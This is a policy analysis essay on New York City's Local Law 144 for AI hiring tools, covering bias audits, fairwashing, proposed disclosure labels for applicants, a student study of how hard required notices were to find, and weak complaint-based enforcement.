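### Could the city ask for more?

Employers already object to the cost of the existing audits. In Gothamist's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools* (2023), business advocates worried about spending tens of thousands of dollars to comply. When Stoyanovich responded in 2020 to the claim that the city could not afford oversight, she said that nobody would accept food, medicine or bridges without evidence that they were safe and worked. Whether a small employer can afford an audit is a different question.

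The cost of an audit depends on what it tests. Rhea and colleagues paid about $3,000 for subscriptions to both products, not counting their own time. Testing whether a tool predicts job performance takes much longer, because someone must record candidates' scores and later compare them with how well the people hired did their jobs. A company that hires five people a year would have too few cases, but a vendor with hundreds of customers might have enough. That is a good reason to make the vendor responsible for testing validity, much as Int 1894 originally proposed for bias audits.

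Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to some tests than to others. Rhea and colleagues tested stability without seeing any code or training data. But to judge job relevance, an auditor needs to know which features the tool uses, and vendors may regard those as proprietary. A vendor could show them to an auditor in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. Interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest that this trust would require professional standards for auditors.

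The lack of an agreed standard of validity is a harder problem. Employers often judge performance by supervisors' ratings, which can contain the same biases as past hiring. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether personality tests predict performance at all. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter complained that the law did not define an adequate procedure even for the existing audits, and asked for rules that went beyond impact ratios.

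Rhea and colleagues avoided this dispute by testing tools against the vendors' own assumptions. That is a minimal test, but a tool that fails it has a serious problem whichever theory of personality is right. They also wrote that audits "must not be one-size-fits-all", which seems to conflict with Stoyanovich's call for uniform criteria. The city can satisfy both by standardizing the questions and letting the tests vary. It could require every auditor to report what the tool claims to predict, how that claim was tested, and on whom, while allowing different tests for a résumé screener and a video interview.

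Finally, employment law does not fully address validity, because an employer has to justify its selection method only when the method produces a disparity. DCWP based its calculations on federal guidelines for employee selection. Groves and colleagues, describing federal practice in 2024, wrote that an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 may face scrutiny and often needs a further justification for its selection method. An employer could choose candidates by coin flip for years without having to show that the method works, because a coin flip produces no disparity on average.

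### Fairwashing and the case for an imperfect law

Fortune (2021) reported that Stoyanovich supports using AI to filter very large numbers of applications, and that she thought better language processing could find skills applicants had not listed, such as crisis management in someone with military experience.

Stoyanovich told Gothamist that the audits under Local Law 144 could lead to "fairwashing", a stamp of approval for programs that are little better than chance. She compared this to putting a smiley face on tools that are "otherwise broken".

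Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

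Yet she defended the law. She acknowledged its loopholes but said it was "much better than not having a law", according to NYU Tandon's *New York City moves to regulate how AI is used in hiring*. "And until you try to regulate, you won't learn how," she added.

These positions are compatible only if what people learn from the law outweighs the false reassurance it creates. Some critics thought it would not. The 2021 Fast Company article *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring* argued that auditing was not ready to be written into law and called for a moratorium on the tools until it was. A moratorium would prevent fairwashing, but employers would go back to manual hiring, which can also be biased and arbitrary, and nobody would audit it.

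The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) took a position closer to hers. Schwarz, in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, told DCWP that the law "falls far short" of comprehensive protection, but urged the department to strengthen the rules, not abandon them. The NYCLU later wrote that, as it had predicted, the law was proving too weak to root out bias. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, was more worried that others would copy the law. He told Gothamist that because of its weaknesses it "shouldn't be viewed as a model".

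The argument from learning has some support. DCWP changed its calculation for scoring tools after public comments on the first draft. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to document their systems and think about how they used AI. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but improves the ones that follow. Researchers also learned a lot about what goes wrong in compulsory audits, and Gerchick and colleagues used this to make ten recommendations for future laws.

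But most of these lessons are about the law's defects, and they will help job seekers in New York only if the Council or DCWP corrects those defects. Agreeing on a full test of validity could take years. Until then, the city could reduce fairwashing at little expense by requiring each published summary to state that the auditor did not test whether the tool works.

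## What job seekers should be told, and who makes the law work

On January 23, 2023, Stoyanovich told DCWP that bias audits were an important part of Local Law 144 but, in her opinion, less important than the notice employers must give before they use a hiring tool. She now put disclosure first, after listing it last among four recommendations in her November testimony.

She objected that the rule-making had dealt almost entirely with audits. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's own list of the changes it made to its drafts after public comments supports her. Of the fourteen changes listed, twelve concerned the audits or their published results, two concerned which software the law covers, and none concerned the notice.

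Because an audit describes groups, a woman rejected by a hiring tool can learn from the audit how often the tool selects women, but not why it rejected her. Stoyanovich wanted employers to tell applicants, before and after screening, which factors go into the decision. Beforehand, an applicant could decide whether to take part, or ask for an accommodation such as extra time on a test. After a rejection, she could correct a mistake about her experience, or argue that the employer had judged her on something irrelevant to the job.

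Disabled applicants have the most to gain from early notice. In the ACLU's *Letter to Chair Burrows re EEOC priorities on automated systems* (2024), civil rights groups argued that many automated hiring tools measure traits tied to disability. They concluded that employers can't comply with federal disability law unless they tell workers enough to raise concerns and request an accommodation or a different test. An applicant has no reason to ask for another format if she doesn't know that software will score her speech in a video interview.

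Stoyanovich also said that notices would help establish whether a tool's predictions are valid, but they can do so only in part. If a notice lists "dominance" among the traits screened, anyone can ask why a bookkeeper needs it. But a list of traits would not have revealed that Crystal, one of the personality tools her team tested, scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text.

### What applicants get under the law

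When the Council passed the bill in November 2021, Stoyanovich called the disclosure requirements its best part. She expected them to "shine a light" on the features that hiring software uses, according to NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich comments on NYC bill to rein in AI hiring tools*.

The law's text, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021), sets no format or level of detail for the qualifications and characteristics that a notice must name, and it doesn't require employers to explain why any of them matters for the job. How much job seekers learn from a notice therefore depends on the employer, who could probably comply with a phrase as general as "communication skills".

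The required ten business days' notice may give job seekers no time to prepare. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, a notice on an employer's website doesn't have to mention a particular position, and the ten days run from the date the notice went up, regardless of when the employer advertised the job. A company can therefore post one general notice, wait ten business days, and then screen applicants for any new job on the day they apply.

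In 2021 NYU Tandon said the bill would give candidates the option of another process, such as human review. Under DCWP's final rules, candidates can ask for another process, but the employer can refuse. Other laws may require the employer to accommodate a disabled applicant.

Applicants can also find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. If the employer's website doesn't give these details, the employer has 30 days to answer a written request. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to explain a rejection.

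### Two labels for one job

Stoyanovich proposed to fill these gaps with a "nutritional label" for job applicants, modeled on the ingredient labels on packaged food. The ADS Cards of 2019, by contrast, would have described city systems to officials and the task force. In her 2020 testimony, she said the label should be comprehensible, meaning short, simple and clear, and actionable, so that applicants can do something with the information. It should also be comparable, so that they can see where they stand across employers and vendors, which implies a common standard.

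By 2021 she had split the idea into two labels. Applicants would see a posting label before applying, and those turned down would get a decision label. She presented both in a Wall Street Journal article that September, "Hiring and AI: Let job candidates know why they were rejected".

The following job is invented to illustrate both labels. A hotel group in Queens advertises for a payroll clerk, and 200 people apply. The posting label reads:

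- **Steps:** You submit a résumé and take a 20-minute online spreadsheet test. Software combines the two into a score. A payroll manager interviews the 15 people with the highest scores.
- **Data:** Your résumé and your test answers. We do not look at social media.
- **What we screen for:** Two years of payroll work, a payroll certificate, and accuracy with spreadsheets.
- **Your options:** Write to this address for extra time or for a test that works with a screen reader.

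One applicant doesn't get an interview. Her decision label reads:

| Requirement | What the software recorded | Source | The other 199 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of payroll work | 8 months | Job titles and dates on résumé | 110 met it |
| Payroll certificate | None | Résumé | 60 had one |
| Spreadsheet test | 84 out of 100 | Online test | Median score 71 |

She has done payroll for three years, but for most of that time her title was "hotel administrator", so the software missed it. She can ask the employer to correct the record, and she can rewrite her résumé before applying elsewhere. She can also take the certification exam, which is Stoyanovich's example of a useful response. She does not need to practice spreadsheets. If the label had shown that the software took off points for a long commute, she could have disputed whether that was relevant.

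Under Local Law 144 as it stands, the same woman might have found a line on the company's website saying that software assesses "experience, credentials and technical skills", but she would have received nothing after the rejection.

The labels would also inform employers, who often don't know what their software looks for. Stoyanovich hoped managers would see the factors the software uses and "decide if those factors need to be changed", according to NYU Tandon's *Hiring and AI*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal article. NYU Tandon's *LinkedIn Recruiter needs a ‘nutrition label,’ researchers say* describes a later study by her center, which proposed a label to show recruiters how LinkedIn generates its search results.

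A decision label is easy to produce for software that checks explicit requirements, as in the payroll example. When a model weighs hundreds of features of a résumé, there may be no short list of reasons for its score, and a plausible summary could misstate how the model reached it. Stoyanovich argued in the Wall Street Journal that employers can use AI well to find clear matches with stated requirements, but that AI can't exercise judgment. If she is right, a tool whose decisions can't be labeled accurately shouldn't be making this kind of decision anyway, though an employer who is happy with the people it finds would disagree.

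### Unread, gamed or secret

The most obvious objection is that people won't read the labels. *Null Compliance*, the 2024 study of how employers responded to the law, reviews earlier research on disclosure and finds that it helps only some people in some circumstances. Reading all the privacy policies a person encounters online would take hundreds of hours a year. Disclosure can also backfire, as in one field experiment where equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. The review also cites an analysis of many studies of food labels, the model for Stoyanovich's proposal.

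A short standard label should do better than a privacy policy, and the decision label also reaches people who have just lost a job opportunity and want to know why. It can be useful even if some applicants don't read it. Stoyanovich wanted workers' representatives to help design the labels, and a union or job counselor who saw dozens of them could notice patterns that one applicant would miss.

However, someone who needs work may have to accept a screening process she dislikes, even after reading about it. She also can't compare its bias with that of human reviewers, which employers don't have to report. The argument from consent is therefore weaker than the arguments from accommodation and correction.

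Whether applicants could use a label to game a hiring tool depends on what the tool measures. An applicant who earns a certificate because the label mentioned it becomes better qualified. Repeating the word "payroll" twenty times in a résumé doesn't improve anyone's qualifications, but software that rewards it was already a poor way to assess applicants. Personality questionnaires are more vulnerable, because an applicant who learns that the employer wants conscientious people can answer accordingly.

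Trade secrecy is a weak objection to the posting label, which names criteria without revealing code or the weight of each factor. Local Law 144 already requires employers to name those criteria. The law has no general exemption for trade secrets, and bars disclosure only where it would break another law or interfere with a police investigation. A vendor might argue that revealing its secrets would break another law. The decision label reveals more, since a competitor who collected enough of them could estimate the cut-off scores. It also raises a privacy problem when few people apply. If there were only two candidates, comparing one with "other applicants" would reveal the other's results.

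### Teaching the public

Stoyanovich told the Council in 2020 that the law "relies on an informed public". She meant that job applicants have to understand what employers disclose to them and that citizens should have a say in the standards for audits. She asked the city to pay for public education about data and algorithms. The task force had recommended something similar, but she said the city had not acted on it. Officials said the pandemic had slowed public engagement, and she answered that her center was engaging the public online.

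The NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Public Engagement Showreel*, dated December 2020, describes this work. The center held three one-hour online workshops with the Queens Public Library, which nearly 100 people attended. The teachers explained algorithms by comparing them to a sourdough bread recipe. A public forum in November had 140 live viewers. The center counted more than 300 participants in ten weeks, though the workshops and forum account for only about 240.

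One participant asked whether there was any way to tell if a company was using AI. Another wanted to know how to minimize bias when applying "as a racial minority". Participants also wanted advice on using the software to their advantage. One said, "I don't think I have a choice to not share my data."

These are the center's own figures, from a document meant to persuade Council members to work with it. They count attendance and do not measure whether anyone learned anything or used it in a job search. People who join a workshop on hiring algorithms are also probably more interested in the subject than most New Yorkers. The questions are still useful evidence of what some job seekers didn't know and wanted to find out.

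The center later developed "We are AI", a five-week course, and launched it in May 2021 with the library and the education nonprofit P2PU, according to NYU Tandon's *Innovative free course empowers citizens to advocate for ethical AI* (2021). The course is accompanied by comic books in English and Spanish. When NYU Tandon (2022) publicized a later series, Stoyanovich said that many people were not even aware such systems existed.

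### Who took part in writing the rules

In November 2022 and again in January 2023, Stoyanovich complained to DCWP that commercial interests had dominated the debate, while the people the law was meant to protect had hardly been heard. She asked the city to involve job seekers, employees and their representatives in writing the rules and carrying them out.

DCWP's description of the comments it received fits this fairly well, since it mentions employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy organizations, but no individual job seekers. Advocacy groups such as the NYCLU did argue for workers' interests. Stoyanovich spoke at the January hearing from a classroom with about 90 of her students.

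The readers' comments about age discrimination gave her some evidence that the public would raise different issues. They were responding to "We need laws to take on racism and sexism in hiring technology", the New York Times article she published in March 2021 with Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the journalist Hilke Schellmann. Newspaper readers who comment are not a representative sample either, but they identified a real gap in the required audit.

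### 155 students look for the notices

If the law depends on an informed public, people must at least be able to find the information. *Null Compliance* tested this in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. After an hour of training, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

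Across 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with openings in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

The students clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers had put the documents in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of common questions, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. The researchers had told the students to flag anything that could plausibly be an audit report, and only 31 percent of the documents they flagged were. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

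A missing notice doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The company may use no such tool, or may have sent its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they never applied. It may have concluded that its software doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* pointed out, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Other explanations involve a breach: the employer has never heard of the law, is using a tool while it looks for an auditor, or is hiding an audit. The notice may also exist on a page that nobody can find. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

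Of the 26 employers that replied to the team, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, two sent audit reports the team had missed, and one said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. That last reply may be the clearest sign in the study that the law changed an employer's behavior.

The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. But the main lesson for Stoyanovich's argument, that education can't make up for missing or buried disclosures, doesn't depend on the exact rate. These students knew about the law and what to look for, which is more than a public course could achieve for most people, and they still usually found nothing. A standard label on every job posting would have helped them far more than another hour of training.

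### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It asks complainants for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Its example of a violation is a tool "used without notice", but an applicant in that situation is unlikely to know that there was a tool, let alone its name. This makes an employer that posts no notice harder to catch than one that posts a poor notice.

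The New York State Comptroller published an audit of this system in December 2025. The Comptroller reviewed July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement, and called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post for businesses, reports two complaints in those two years.

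The auditors found reasons for the low number besides the possibility that employers were obeying the law. They made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline for residents, and 75 percent never reached DCWP. The department's website also gave unclear instructions for filing a complaint. Even someone who knew an employer had used a tool illegally might have failed to report it.

The auditors then repeated some of DCWP's work. The department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies posted and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They said DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. A competent reviewer could find these problems in what the companies had already published, without a member of the public noticing them first.

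This complicates Stoyanovich's claim that the law needs an informed public to be effective. Applicants are best placed to spot an error about themselves or to say that they need an accommodation. But they would struggle to discover a hidden tool or check an auditor's arithmetic, which a regulator can do without waiting for them.

Employers with bad audit results also have a reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio could be used as evidence in one. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If DCWP rarely detects missing audits, an employer may risk less money by withholding a bad audit than by posting it.

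DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, adopt written procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could matter most because they would let the department test an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover its software.

In January 2026 DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for more investigations and higher penalties. In August 2026 DCWP's page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the same duties and invited the public to report violations. A bill in the State Assembly, *A. 3779*, would require yearly assessments that cover validity as well as disparate impact. Employers would have to submit them to a public registry and give them to employees whom the tool might affect. Job seekers would no longer have to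 search company websites, but the registry would still omit any employer that wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it.
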